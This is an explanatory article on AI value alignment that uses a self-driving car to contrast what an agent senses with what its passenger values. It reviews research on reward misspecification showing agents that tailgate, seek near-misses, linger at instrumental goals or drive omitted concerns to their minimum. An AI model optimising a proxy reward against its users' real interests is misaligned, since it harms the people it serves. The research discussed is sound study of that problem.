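# Matching what an artificial agent perceives to what its user cares about

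## What the agent senses and what the user cares about

A self-driving car chooses its actions based on what it can measure, such as the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of the cars around it. Its passenger judges the ride by whether she arrives unhurt, on time and not carsick. The car can easily work out whether she is late from a clock and a map, but estimating danger takes more guesswork, and the car has no sensor for carsickness.

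When an artificial agent (any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them) works on someone's behalf, it can choose actions only by its own variables, but the results matter to that person through the variables she cares about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, have worked on this gap since the early 2000s. They have tried to make the agent's variables track the person's, or have worked out what happens when they don't.

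The field's standard teaching example, an automated taxi, shows the gap between what an agent senses and what its user cares about. *CS 3243* (2004), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, gives the taxi's performance measure as a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip that also maximises profit. The taxi's sensors are cameras, sonar, a speedometer, GPS, an odometer, engine sensors and a keyboard. The speedometer is relevant to whether the trip is fast, but none of the listed sensors measures comfort.

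### Two descriptions of one drive

*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a simple driving agent. The agent is one of several hundred simulated cars on a three-lane freeway loop with no entrances or exits, and it is the only one that learns. It can sense its own target speed, the presence and relative speed of six surrounding cars, the distance to the car ahead and the car behind, and whether a lane change is safe. It has six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, cruise, move one lane left, move one lane right, and brake hard.

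Each of those readings is a *percept*, a quantity the agent can sense directly or compute from its sensor readings. For example, the car computes its time to impact by dividing the gap ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. In *Intelligent agents*, Russell, Norvig and Roli write the agent as a function f : P\* → A, where P\* is the set of possible percept histories and A is the set of actions. So if two situations produce the same percept history, the agent does the same thing in both, however different they are for the passenger.

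The *agent's frame* is the set of variables in which the agent describes its situation, whether they come directly from sensors, are designed by an engineer or are learned. The *user's frame* is the set of variables in which a person describes and values the same situation. A *feature* is any single variable in either frame. For example, time to impact is a feature in the car's frame, and nausea is a feature in the passenger's.

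An agent's *ontology* is the set of entities and states that its model uses to describe the world. The simulated car's ontology includes lanes, neighbouring cars, gaps and speeds, but no passenger. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model infers from its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, a more elaborate car might use a neighbouring car's drift towards the lane marking to estimate whether that car's driver intends to change lanes. The intention is a latent variable because no camera records it.

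### Utility and reward

In the user's frame, *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. In the agent's frame, *reward* is the number the agent's designers set it to maximise. Many of the problems in this subject come from treating the two as the same number.

Outcomes are usually uncertain, so what counts in a decision is *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under a given action, then add up the products. In symbols, for an action a and outcomes o,

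EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

Suppose the passenger rates arriving on time and unhurt at 100, arriving late and unhurt at 70, and a crash at −100,000 (the figures are invented). Staying behind a slow lorry will certainly make her late, which is worth 70. Overtaking gets her there on time but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash, so it is worth 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 100,000 = −0.1, and she would rather stay behind the lorry.

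The car makes the same calculation with reward in place of utility, so its choice depends on how its designers define the reward. Shapiro and Gervasio wrote several reward functions for their simulated car. The "airport driver" loses reward only as its speed departs from the target speed. The "safe driver" loses reward when the time to impact with the car ahead or behind gets short. The "goldfish driver", which they imagine carrying a fishbowl as luggage, loses reward for every change of speed or lane. The airport driver would probably overtake the lorry, because its reward counts a crash only as a loss of speed.

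Such a car could be perfectly rational. Course slides from the University of Washington define a rational agent as one that takes whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given its percepts so far and its built-in knowledge. Rationality in this sense doesn't protect the passenger if the measure leaves out something she cares about.

The goldfish reward contains speed changes and lane changes rather than queasiness itself. The car can register these changes, and they accompany queasiness often enough that a designer might settle for them. But the car cannot determine from what it registers whether they match the passenger's queasiness closely enough.

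### Conditional independence

We can use *conditional independence*, an idea from probability theory, to say precisely when a set of features is good enough. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other.

Take the accelerator pedal, the gap to the next car, and danger. If you don't know the gap, the pedal is informative, since a car that has just been accelerating is more likely to be close to the one in front. But once you know the gap, the pedal that produced it tells you nothing more about danger. Ten metres is ten metres, whether the car closed in or the car ahead slowed down. In symbols,

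P(danger | gap, pedal) = P(danger | gap).

The gap alone isn't quite enough. A ten-metre gap that is shrinking quickly is worse than one that is growing, and the pedal is some evidence of which is happening. The gap and the closing speed together come much nearer to being enough, and if they still fell short (on a wet road, say), the designer would have to add another variable. Conditional independence is always a claim about a particular list of features, and someone who knows about roads can dispute it.

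The claim also depends on which concern is being considered. Features that are sufficient for judging danger may not be sufficient for judging carsickness. Two cars may have the same gap and closing speed, but if one approached smoothly and the other lurched, their passengers will feel quite different. Here, knowing how the pedal was used does add information, because that is what made the passenger ill.

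The relation matters because it shows whether an agent can affect someone in ways its reward doesn't capture. Shapiro and Gervasio base their account of alignment on this relation, requiring that the agent be able to change the user's utility only through features that its own reward also depends on. The safe driver roughly meets that condition for a passenger who cares only about collisions, but not for one who gets carsick.

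### Four ways the frames can fail to meet

Some concerns have no sensor. Carsickness is the obvious one, and engineers deal with it by measuring something else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers driving systems that learn by trial and error from a reward, and reports that their designers typically score comfort by acceleration, sideways acceleration, variation in steering, frequent lane changes or *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives a concrete formula. The comfort part of its reward is

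−|acc(t) − acc(t−1)| / (2 · threshold),

where acc(t) is the car's acceleration at time step t. A car that swings in one step from accelerating at the threshold to braking just as hard loses one point. Jerk is here a *surrogate feature*, a percept that designers install to stand in for something the user cares about and the agent cannot sense directly.

It remains unsettled how well sensor measurements can stand in for a passenger's comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no established standard for comfort in driving rewards. The prevailing industry standard for comfort measures the vibrations that reach a passenger's spine, and its result depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height. The review considers this impractical for cars that may drive empty or change passengers often. It also lists nine publications whose reward functions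 leave out comfort. Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 theorem about driving agents deals with concerns that have no sensor, and later work on incomplete rewards examines what happens when designers omit such a concern. Other experiments address the same gap in systems that learn their features, by training a robot and a vision model to represent what people notice.

A different failure occurs when the designer doesn't know which concepts the user thinks in or what she believes about the agent. Shapiro and Gervasio imagine an automated limousine whose passenger calls out "Slow down!" or "Go around that guy!" whenever she disagrees with the car's choice. Suppose the car obeys and tries to learn from the correction. She may have spoken up because the gap was too small for her or because she felt sick. Perhaps she divides the traffic into drivers she trusts and drivers she doesn't, a distinction the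 car doesn't represent. Or perhaps she wrongly thought that the car hadn't detected the motorcycle on the left. In that case, her words reveal a belief about the car's sensors and very little about what she values, so the car would be wrong to learn to keep further from motorcycles.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that alignment research has concentrated on how unintuitive it is to state an objective as a reward function, and has overlooked a more basic reason people misstate objectives, which is what they expect. If they are right, a better language for writing rewards won't remove the problem, because the passenger would still use it to state the wrong objective. Methods that infer a person's concepts together with her goals illustrate the uncertainty about concepts, and studies of instructions and feedback from people who misjudge the agent illustrate the uncertainty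 about beliefs.

Both of those failures can occur even if the agent's variables never change. Another can occur when the agent gets a new model of the world. Suppose the car's maker replaces the software that picked out six neighbouring cars with software that divides the road into small cells and predicts which cells something will soon occupy. The new model may well be better at avoiding collisions. But the old reward penalised a short time to impact with *the car ahead*, and the new model has only cells. Somebody has to decide which patterns of cells count as the car ahead, and the old reward function doesn't specify how, because its author never considered the question. Work on keeping a goal fixed when the agent's model of the world changes illustrates this failure.

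Some agents learn their own variables. An engineer who writes "distance to the car ahead" into a program knows what that number means, but a neural network that learns to drive from camera images has many internal numbers that nobody named. Some of them, alone or in combination, may closely track the distance to the next car. Some may even track the passenger's comfort, if the training data contained any trace of it. In the carsickness case, the car lacked this information. A learned model may contain it, but people still have to find it and check that they have identified it correctly, since a number that has matched the distance on every road so far may not match it on the next. Two lines of work illustrate this difficulty. One is the diamond vault problem, a thought experiment in which people want to read off from a machine's learned model whether a diamond is still in its vault. The other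 is research on which latent variables two different models must share.

A real system can have several of these problems at once, but it is still useful to distinguish them because a fix for one may not help with another. For example, an extra sensor in the seat might help with carsickness, but it would not help a passenger who misjudges what the car can detect.

### The principal-agent problem

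Economists have long studied a similar difficulty between people, the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that the two parties' preferences don't align and that the principal measures performance imperfectly. The principal can reward only what someone measures. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure.

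The parallel with reward functions is close enough that AI researchers have borrowed the framework. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) draws on the same economics to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the conflict has a different source in AI. A teacher has her own interests, whereas an AI system's goal is whatever its designer gave it, so a conflict arises when the stated reward departs from what people value.

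A second difference, which gets less attention, is that the school and the teacher both know what creativity is. They could agree about which pupils have it, even though the school can't put it in a pay formula. Most of the economic theory takes this shared understanding for granted. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* observes that the vast majority of principal-agent models assume a principal who understands the environment perfectly and knows every action open to the agent. A small literature studies principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the inability to describe a contingency unambiguously among the reasons why contracts stay incomplete. Even in these cases, the two parties otherwise share a language.

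The passenger and the car don't start with such a language. Before anyone can decide how heavily to penalise carsickness, someone has to find a quantity in the car's frame that rises when the passenger feels ill.

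## Shapiro and Shachter's method for building a matching reward

Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-Agent Value Alignment*, set out to prove that designers can always find quantities of this kind. They start from the principal-agent problem and add the complication of the passenger and the car, which is that the user and the machine have no common *problem frame*, so she can't state her aims in terms that it can use. They identify conditions that trust between such a pair requires and prove that these can always be created. The proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to create the conditions, and this method is the useful part here.

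A car's designer writes its reward directly, so she doesn't need a wage to motivate it. But she still has to work out how to express what the user cares about in a reward that uses only things the car can perceive.

Shapiro and Gervasio lay out the recipe in two steps. The designer begins by making sure that the agent's actions affect the user's utility only through features that the agent's reward depends on. This is *structural alignment*, the conditional independence relation from the driving example. She then chooses the reward's numbers so that the action with the highest expected reward is always the one the user would prefer, which is *functional alignment*. Shapiro and Gervasio credit the proof that both are always achievable, for any user and any agent, to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis at Stanford, *Value-driven agents*. (The word "structural" has since acquired another use. LaCroix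 calls value alignment a structural question because he thinks it is about governance, and he isn't referring to this independence relation.)

### The reward for a single decision

The simplest case is a single choice, such as whether to follow the next car closely or at a distance. The derivation here is reconstructed from the definitions in Shapiro and Gervasio, and the thesis may prove the general result differently.

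Write a for the action, x for the situation that the agent perceives afterwards, and y for the same situation as the user would describe it. The user's utility U depends on y. For any action, her expected utility is an average over the situations that the action might lead to:

E[U | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · E[U | x, a].

If the agent is structurally aligned, U is conditionally independent of a given x (x *screens off* a from U). So E[U | x, a] = E[U | x], and

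E[U | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · E[U | x].

The last term, E[U | x], doesn't depend on the action at all. It is just a number attached to a perceived situation, and a reward function is a list of such numbers. So the designer sets

R(x) = E[U | x],

and the expected reward of every action then equals the user's expected utility for that action. The agent and the user rank the actions identically. The argument needs slightly less than full conditional independence, since only the *average* utility given x has to be the same whichever action led there.

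To supply E[U | x], the user has to consider which of her own situations y the agent's reading x might correspond to, and average their utilities, weighted by how likely each situation is given the reading: E[U | x] = Σ_y P(y | x) · U(y). For example, a reading of "ten metres, closing at five metres per second" might correspond to a mildly tense moment or to a terrifying one.

The user says how good each perceived situation is for her, and the agent works out how likely each action is to lead to each situation, which it can learn by driving. This division of work is sensible because it doesn't require the user to know how to drive or the car to have a concept of fear.

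Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the car perceives only whether the gap ahead is short or long, and the passenger rates a short gap at 40 and a long gap at 90. Following closely leads to a short gap with probability 0.8, and hanging back leads to one with probability 0.1. The expected utilities are

following closely: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50

hanging back: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85.

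The car's rewards are 40 and 90, so it gets the same two totals. It hangs back, and she is happy with that.

Now suppose that whenever the car hangs back, another driver swerves in front of it and then moves on. The gap soon reopens, so the car's reading is the same as before, but the fright makes hanging back worth 50 less to the passenger. Its value to her is now 85 − 50 = 35, so she would rather the car follow closely, which is worth 50. The car has no sensor for cut-ins, so it still computes 85 and hangs back.

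Changing the rewards for the two gaps won't fix this. Let s be the reward for a short gap and l the reward for a long one. Following closely beats hanging back only if 0.8s + 0.2l is greater than 0.1s + 0.9l, which simplifies to s > l. So the designer can get the right choice here only by making the car prefer short gaps, which would make it tailgate on every road where nobody cuts in. The fault is in the list of features, because a long gap is worth 40 to the passenger when it results from hanging back and 90 when it results from driving close, so no single number for "long gap" is correct.

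Adding a cut-in sensor fixes the fault. The car can now perceive four situations, so the passenger has to give two more ratings. She rates a short gap at 40 and a long gap at 90 when there is no cut-in, and at −10 and 40 after one. The car calculates that hanging back is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 40 = 35, so it follows closely, as she would want.

### Why alignment is always possible, and what it costs

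The proof that alignment is possible between any user and any agent, even one with very poor sensors, relies on letting x be the agent's full record of its own actions and observations. Because this record includes the action, someone who knows the record learns nothing more about utility from being told the action, so the independence condition holds automatically.

In the cut-in example, suppose the car no longer has the new sensor, and its reward depends on the gap and on what the car itself just did. The passenger knows that hanging back invites cut-ins, so she rates a long gap at 40 if the car hung back and at 90 if it followed closely. She rates a short gap at −10 if the car hung back and at 40 if it followed closely. The car again computes 35 for hanging back and 50 for following closely, and chooses correctly even though it cannot detect a cut-in.

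But without the sensor, the passenger had to do the forecasting herself. She had to know that hanging back causes cut-ins, whereas with the sensor she only had to say how much she dislikes them, and the car could learn how often they happen. If she is wrong about what causes cut-ins, the car will be wrong too, and nothing it experiences on the road will correct it. In the extreme case, the agent perceives only its own action, and the user assigns 50 to following closely and 35 to hanging back. The agent is then perfectly aligned, but only because the user has already made the decision for it.

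The theorem holds, but the work needed to apply it depends heavily on the features. Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the assessment problem can become quite large without good features. If the agent has twenty features, each with two possible values, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations to rate. At ten seconds each, that would take the user about 121 days without sleep. Rating full records would take even more work. A car with six actions can produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different sequences of actions in ten steps, not counting differences in what it observed.

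The remedy is to install good surrogate features. Shapiro and Gervasio ask that these stand in for only a subset of the features that determine the user's utility. If three well-chosen percepts, such as the gap, the closing speed and cut-ins, capture all of the car's influence on the passenger, and each has two values, she has eight combinations to rate. The designers choose the surrogates first, then obtain the ratings in what Shapiro and Gervasio call simultaneous assessment experiments.

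A subset is enough because the agent doesn't influence everything the user cares about. For example, the passenger may find short gaps much worse after a bad night's sleep, but the car's driving doesn't affect how she slept, so the car can remain aligned without a sensor for tiredness. Its reward for a short gap will be an average over her good and bad nights, and it will drive the same way after both. A car that could detect tiredness would serve her better. Structural alignment rules out hidden side effects, but an aligned agent can still fail to respond to conditions that matter to the user.

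Designers can also reduce the number of ratings they need by assuming that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. With 20 binary features, they then need only 21 numbers, one for each feature and a constant. The reward functions in Shapiro's driving experiments were linear in this way. However, the assumption is often false. For example, a short gap at 70 miles per hour is much worse than the separate penalties for a short gap and for that speed would add up to, so a linear reward understates the danger.

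Another approach is to watch what people choose instead of asking them for numbers. Shapiro and Gervasio describe INCA, a scheduling assistant for people who respond to hazardous material incidents. INCA shows its user several candidate schedules, the user picks one to develop further, and the program adjusts its weights on schedule features to fit that choice. The user has much less rating to do, but the method works only with features that someone has already given the program, so the designer still has to find the surrogates.

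Most designers instead write the reward by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and found near-universal flaws. This doesn't show that Shapiro and Shachter's procedure would do better, but it does suggest that a designer's intuition is a poor substitute for asking users what they care about.

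### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that a functionally aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and that its designers know this before they deploy it and before it has learned anything from its environment. They call this the "be all you can be" guarantee, and think it should make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents.

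A methodology paper in the AAAI symposium collection *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation* (2004) turns the goal of aligning reward with utility into a procedure for building agents that provably act in their users' best interests. It starts from the premise that people hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because the systems seem risky. The paper attributes this problem to poor communication rather than to a lack of skill, the usual diagnosis. On this view, the agent needs a better representation of the user's interests so that its choices won't have unintended effects.

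How much does "provably" buy? A good deal depends on the word "can".

The guarantee covers only what the agent aims at, and an agent with the right aims can still have wrong beliefs. In the gap example without cut-ins, hanging back leads to a short gap one time in ten. If the car has just started learning and believes the figure is nine times in ten, it values hanging back at 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45. Following closely is worth 50, so it does that, which is a bad choice even though its reward function is perfect. With enough experience it should correct itself, and Shapiro's thesis includes a proof that the learning method converges. But the proof relies on Markov assumptions, meaning roughly that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A car that senses only six neighbours may violate those assumptions quite often, since traffic further up the road can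 be very different even when the car's readings are the same.

The user's ratings can also be wrong. R(x) combines her utility with her beliefs about what the readings mean, so a passenger who has no idea what three seconds to impact feels like will rate it inaccurately, and the agent will then maximise a reward that includes her mistake.

A feature list that captures all the car's effects on its passenger on a freeway may miss some in a town, where the car can upset her by frightening cyclists. The theorem guarantees that some adequate list exists for the town, but it doesn't show the designer that the freeway list is no longer adequate. The car can't detect this either, because the missing effects are by definition absent from its reward.

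Later work supports the worry about beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system whose values differ somewhat from hers. It weighs the difference in values against the agent's accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). Trusting an agent with every problem requires near-perfect alignment and total trust in the agent's beliefs, conditions that rarely hold in practice. Shapiro and Shachter's 2003 guarantee meets at most the first of these conditions.

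Under the same analysis, delegating in a specific context can be the best choice even when the misalignment is significant. In the gap example, if a cut-in reduced the value to the passenger by 20 instead of 50, hanging back would be worth 65 to her, and the car without a cut-in sensor would still make the choice she prefers. The missing sensor does harm only when the loss from a cut-in is more than 35, the difference between 85 and 50. A designer who knows that the loss is small could reasonably leave out the sensor, even though the car then fails the structural condition.

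Alignment alone also doesn't determine how good the agent will be. A blind agent and a sharp-eyed one can both be aligned with the principal, but she should prefer the one that can see, so she needs a way to rank them. Shapiro and Shachter end with several distinctions that let her rank agents by the expected quality of their behaviour.

### The freeway experiments

The agents in Shapiro's driving experiments were programs in Icarus, a language for specifying the behaviour of agents that learn. An Icarus program is a plan with some choices left open. On every cycle, the driving program checks a list of situations in order and responds to the first that applies: an imminent collision, for which it brakes hard; a slower car ahead in its lane; a speed other than its target; or a faster car coming up behind. If none applies, it cruises. Some situations allow only one response, but when there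 is a slower car ahead, the car can cruise, slow down, move left or move right, and it has to learn which is best.

The agent learns with SHARSHA, which extends a standard reinforcement learning method called SARSA. A SARSA agent estimates, for each action in each state, the total reward it can expect from then on, and revises the estimate after every step. A SHARSHA agent also keeps these estimates for whole subplans, so braking to avoid trouble and braking to reach the target speed can have different values. Each estimate is a linear function of what the car currently observes.

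Shapiro and his colleagues used this design to test their *separation hypothesis*, that an effective way to build an agent is to encode what it may do separately from what it prefers. In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) gave the same driving plan to four drivers that differed only in their rewards.

| Driver | Reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Falls as speed departs from the target | Follows at a short distance, much like the goldfish driver |
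| Safe | Rises with the time to impact ahead and behind | Keeps the longest following distance and departs furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Falls with every change of speed or lane | Follows most closely, and pulls out in front of faster cars least often |
| Reckless | Rises with near misses, falls as speed departs from the target | Seeks out potential collisions |

The four drivers developed very different styles, which is good evidence for the separation hypothesis. Some of the differences didn't correspond to anything in the drivers' rewards. The safe driver's reward didn't depend on its target speed, and it strayed from that speed more than any other driver, apparently because it kept adjusting to avoid collisions. The goldfish driver's reward didn't depend on the gap ahead, and it drove closest to the car in front. Shapiro and Gervasio explain this as a cruise control effect,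 in which a driver that resists changing speed tends to gradually close in on slower traffic.

The goldfish driver shows the risk of picking surrogate features. A queasy passenger might well choose this driver, which rarely changes lanes but tailgates the car ahead. If she also cares about safety, its reward is misaligned for her, as later work on incomplete rewards would predict.

The plan kept the reckless driver from simply ramming the car in front. Shapiro and Gervasio write that the reward function is irrelevant wherever the plan determines the behaviour. A designer who can rule out crashing in the plan can therefore worry less about whether the reward penalises it enough, a safeguard that the alignment theorem doesn't provide. The plan also narrows the theorem's guarantee, because an aligned agent does everything it can *within its plan* and will never take the best action if the plan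 leaves it out.

In practice the narrower plan was a large advantage. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001), in *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*, compared a structured plan with a "flat" one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. Both agents had the same reward. The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with a lower score, since its plan ruled out many ways of driving. It learned about two orders of magnitude faster, but it was also still ahead after 250,000 iterations. The structured plan had 24 state-action pairs, compared with over 20,000 in the flat one. The flat agent could in principle have found a policy at least as good, but it had too many possibilities to search in any reasonable time.

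None of these runs tested the alignment theorem on users. The researchers wrote the four reward functions themselves, to produce four characters, and nobody rated situations or reported how it felt to ride with the resulting agents. The experiments show that changing the reward changes the behaviour and that a good plan speeds up learning, but not that a designer can find adequate surrogates for what a real passenger cares about, or that the passenger's ratings would produce a car she likes.

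Shapiro and Gervasio planned a study with people, using their automated limousine. They would record how often the passenger corrected the car and later give her a questionnaire. They predicted that her corrections would become rarer and level off at a rate set by the best policy the car could express within its skills. Giving the car more parameters, they expected, would lower that final rate but make the car slower to reach it. Surrogate features involve the same tradeoff, and here the user would need more patience while the car learned.

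### When a rating already counts the future

The derivation of R(x) = E[U | x] covers a single decision, after which the passenger receives her utility and the process ends. An Icarus car makes a decision on every cycle and maximises its expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. This difference matters because a person's rating of a situation may already include the future she expects from it, and an agent that adds up such ratings over time counts that future repeatedly.

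Suppose a passenger cares only about reaching the airport, which is worth 100 to her. A designer asks her to rate the situation "in the exit lane, terminal in sight", and she says 95, because she is now almost certain to arrive. That is a perfectly good expected utility. But if the designer makes 95 the reward for every minute in the exit lane, a car that sits there for ten minutes collects 950. A car that spends one minute there and then arrives collects 195. (These figures are again invented.)

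Shapiro and Gervasio's instruction, to set the reward for x equal to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation, can be read either way. One remedy is to have the user rate only the minute itself and ignore where it leads, although people may find this unnatural. The designer could also treat the whole trip as a single x and give the reward once, at the end. This fits the theorem, since x can be a full record, but it again requires an enormous number of ratings. A third remedy is to reward only changes in the passenger's rating. Without discounting, the changes over a trip add up to the final rating minus the first one, so the agent gains nothing by sitting in the exit lane.

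*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly things can go without a remedy. It distinguishes a person's *terminal goals*, which she pursues for their own sake, from her *instrumental goals*, which are means to something else. In its opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that cooks more vegetables has misunderstood her and should have looked for healthier ice cream.

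In their formal account, r is a reward function that expresses the terminal goals. The *value* V\* of a state is how much reward, above the long-run average, an agent can expect to collect from there onwards if it acts optimally. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which makes no difference to the agent's preferences. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy consists entirely of value.

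Their example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0. The *instrumental goal* is an intermediate state with a reward of −1. The *terminal goal* gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so it usually stays there a long time. Once it reaches the instrumental goal, it can move on to the terminal goal or stay. The person wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving on.

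Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment.

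Such a proxy could come from ratings like the passenger's. With the same numbers, the instrumental goal has a value about 97 higher than the common state, and the terminal goal about 99 higher. Being one step away from the terminal goal is worth nearly as much as reaching it, which is what the passenger meant when she rated the exit lane at 95. Because the value is so high, mixing even a little of it into the reward can spoil the reward. A calculation from Marklund and colleagues' definition gives a tipping point of β ≈ 0.02, so the agent will stay put forever if barely more than 2 per cent of the proxy is value and the rest is reward.

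Their first theorem generalises this for the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns the person −1 per step.

They also show that a common way of learning rewards produces conflation by itself. In that method, people choose between pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the learning algorithm assumes that they prefer the stretch that contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also care about where each stretch ends up, as someone choosing between two cars cares how they will age. Conflation is then complete, meaning that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, if the stretches are single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the data are unlimited. In the three-state example, complete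 conflation makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer stretches, the algorithm recovers a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too.

These theorems cover one small environment. Marklund and colleagues think the problem will arise more widely where some states with high reward are hard to revisit often and some states with high value but poor reward are easy to stay in. They leave a general theorem for future work, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

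Marklund and colleagues proved their result for choices between stretches of behaviour, so applying it to Shapiro and Shachter's 2003 method, in which a user rates situations directly, is an inference. But the ratings seem at least as exposed to the problem, because an expected utility for a situation is a forecast if the user thinks of utility as how things will turn out. A designer who asked for such ratings and gave them to an agent that sums rewards would have built a proxy close to β = 1. The one-decision proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to this agent.

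The difficulty was hard to notice in the freeway simulator, because the road was an endless loop and no car could arrive anywhere. Yet one of the four drivers was already rewarded for a means rather than an end. Shapiro and Gervasio describe the airport driver as motivated solely by getting to the airport on time, but its reward depends only on its speed, which is a means of getting there. On a real road, a car with this reward would lose some of it by slowing down for the airport exit. Marklund and colleagues note that such rewards are common when people write them by hand, because rewarding the means as well as the end helps an agent learn faster.

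The planned limousine may have been better protected than the method it grew out of. When the passenger says "Slow down!", the car would adjust its estimates of the long-run *value* of slowing down and of cruising, without changing the reward. Her objection probably includes a forecast about the lorry ahead or the bend after it, and forecasts belong in a long-run estimate.

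## What happens when a concern is left out of the reward

A passenger who corrects a self-driving car may eventually teach it about a concern its designer forgot. Many systems get no such corrections and keep pursuing their original reward. Leaving out a concern that the agent can affect violates structural alignment, but that alone doesn't determine how much harm follows.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving a concern out of the reward can be disastrous when that concern competes with the others for limited resources.

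### The theorem on omitted attributes

In their model, the world has L *attributes*, such as safety, speed or comfort, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. She can't change the world herself, so she works through a robot. The robot can reach only states s where C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with each attribute. This constraint works like a budget, since more of any attribute uses some of it up. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

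The person gives the robot a reward that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world continuously, stays within the budget, and in the long run pushes its reward as high as the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it does this, so their result applies to any method of optimisation.

They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose comfort is omitted and is still above that value. The robot could give up a little comfort and spend the freed budget on speed, which its reward includes, so it hasn't yet reached the state with the highest reward. The goldfish driver did something similar when it let the gap ahead shrink.

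This need not be a bad outcome, since the person might gain more from the extra speed than she loses in comfort. The main theorem identifies when she must lose. It has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least u to the person is *compact*. Roughly, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u.
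- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below. This holds for any u, although a lower u may require a lower floor. It also holds whichever attributes the reward includes, as long as the reward omits at least one.

The set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact, so one state in it gives the robot the highest reward. From there, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and slightly increase one that its reward counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher reward than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than u to the person. A robot that keeps raising its reward will therefore end up in states worth less than u.

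The first condition fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. If utility is a + b and the budget is a + b ≤ 100, the robot can move any amount from b to a and the person loses nothing. For the theorem to apply, the trade has to get worse as it goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

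sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. This assumes that utility and the budget are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, and that the amount of budget needed to increase an attribute by one unit never gets close to zero.

To illustrate, suppose there are two attributes, a and b, which can't go below zero and whose total can't exceed 100. Utility is √a + √b, and the agent's reward counts only a. (The numbers are invented.)

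| Stage | a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Agent has used up the slack | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Agent has maximised its reward | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Best for the user | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

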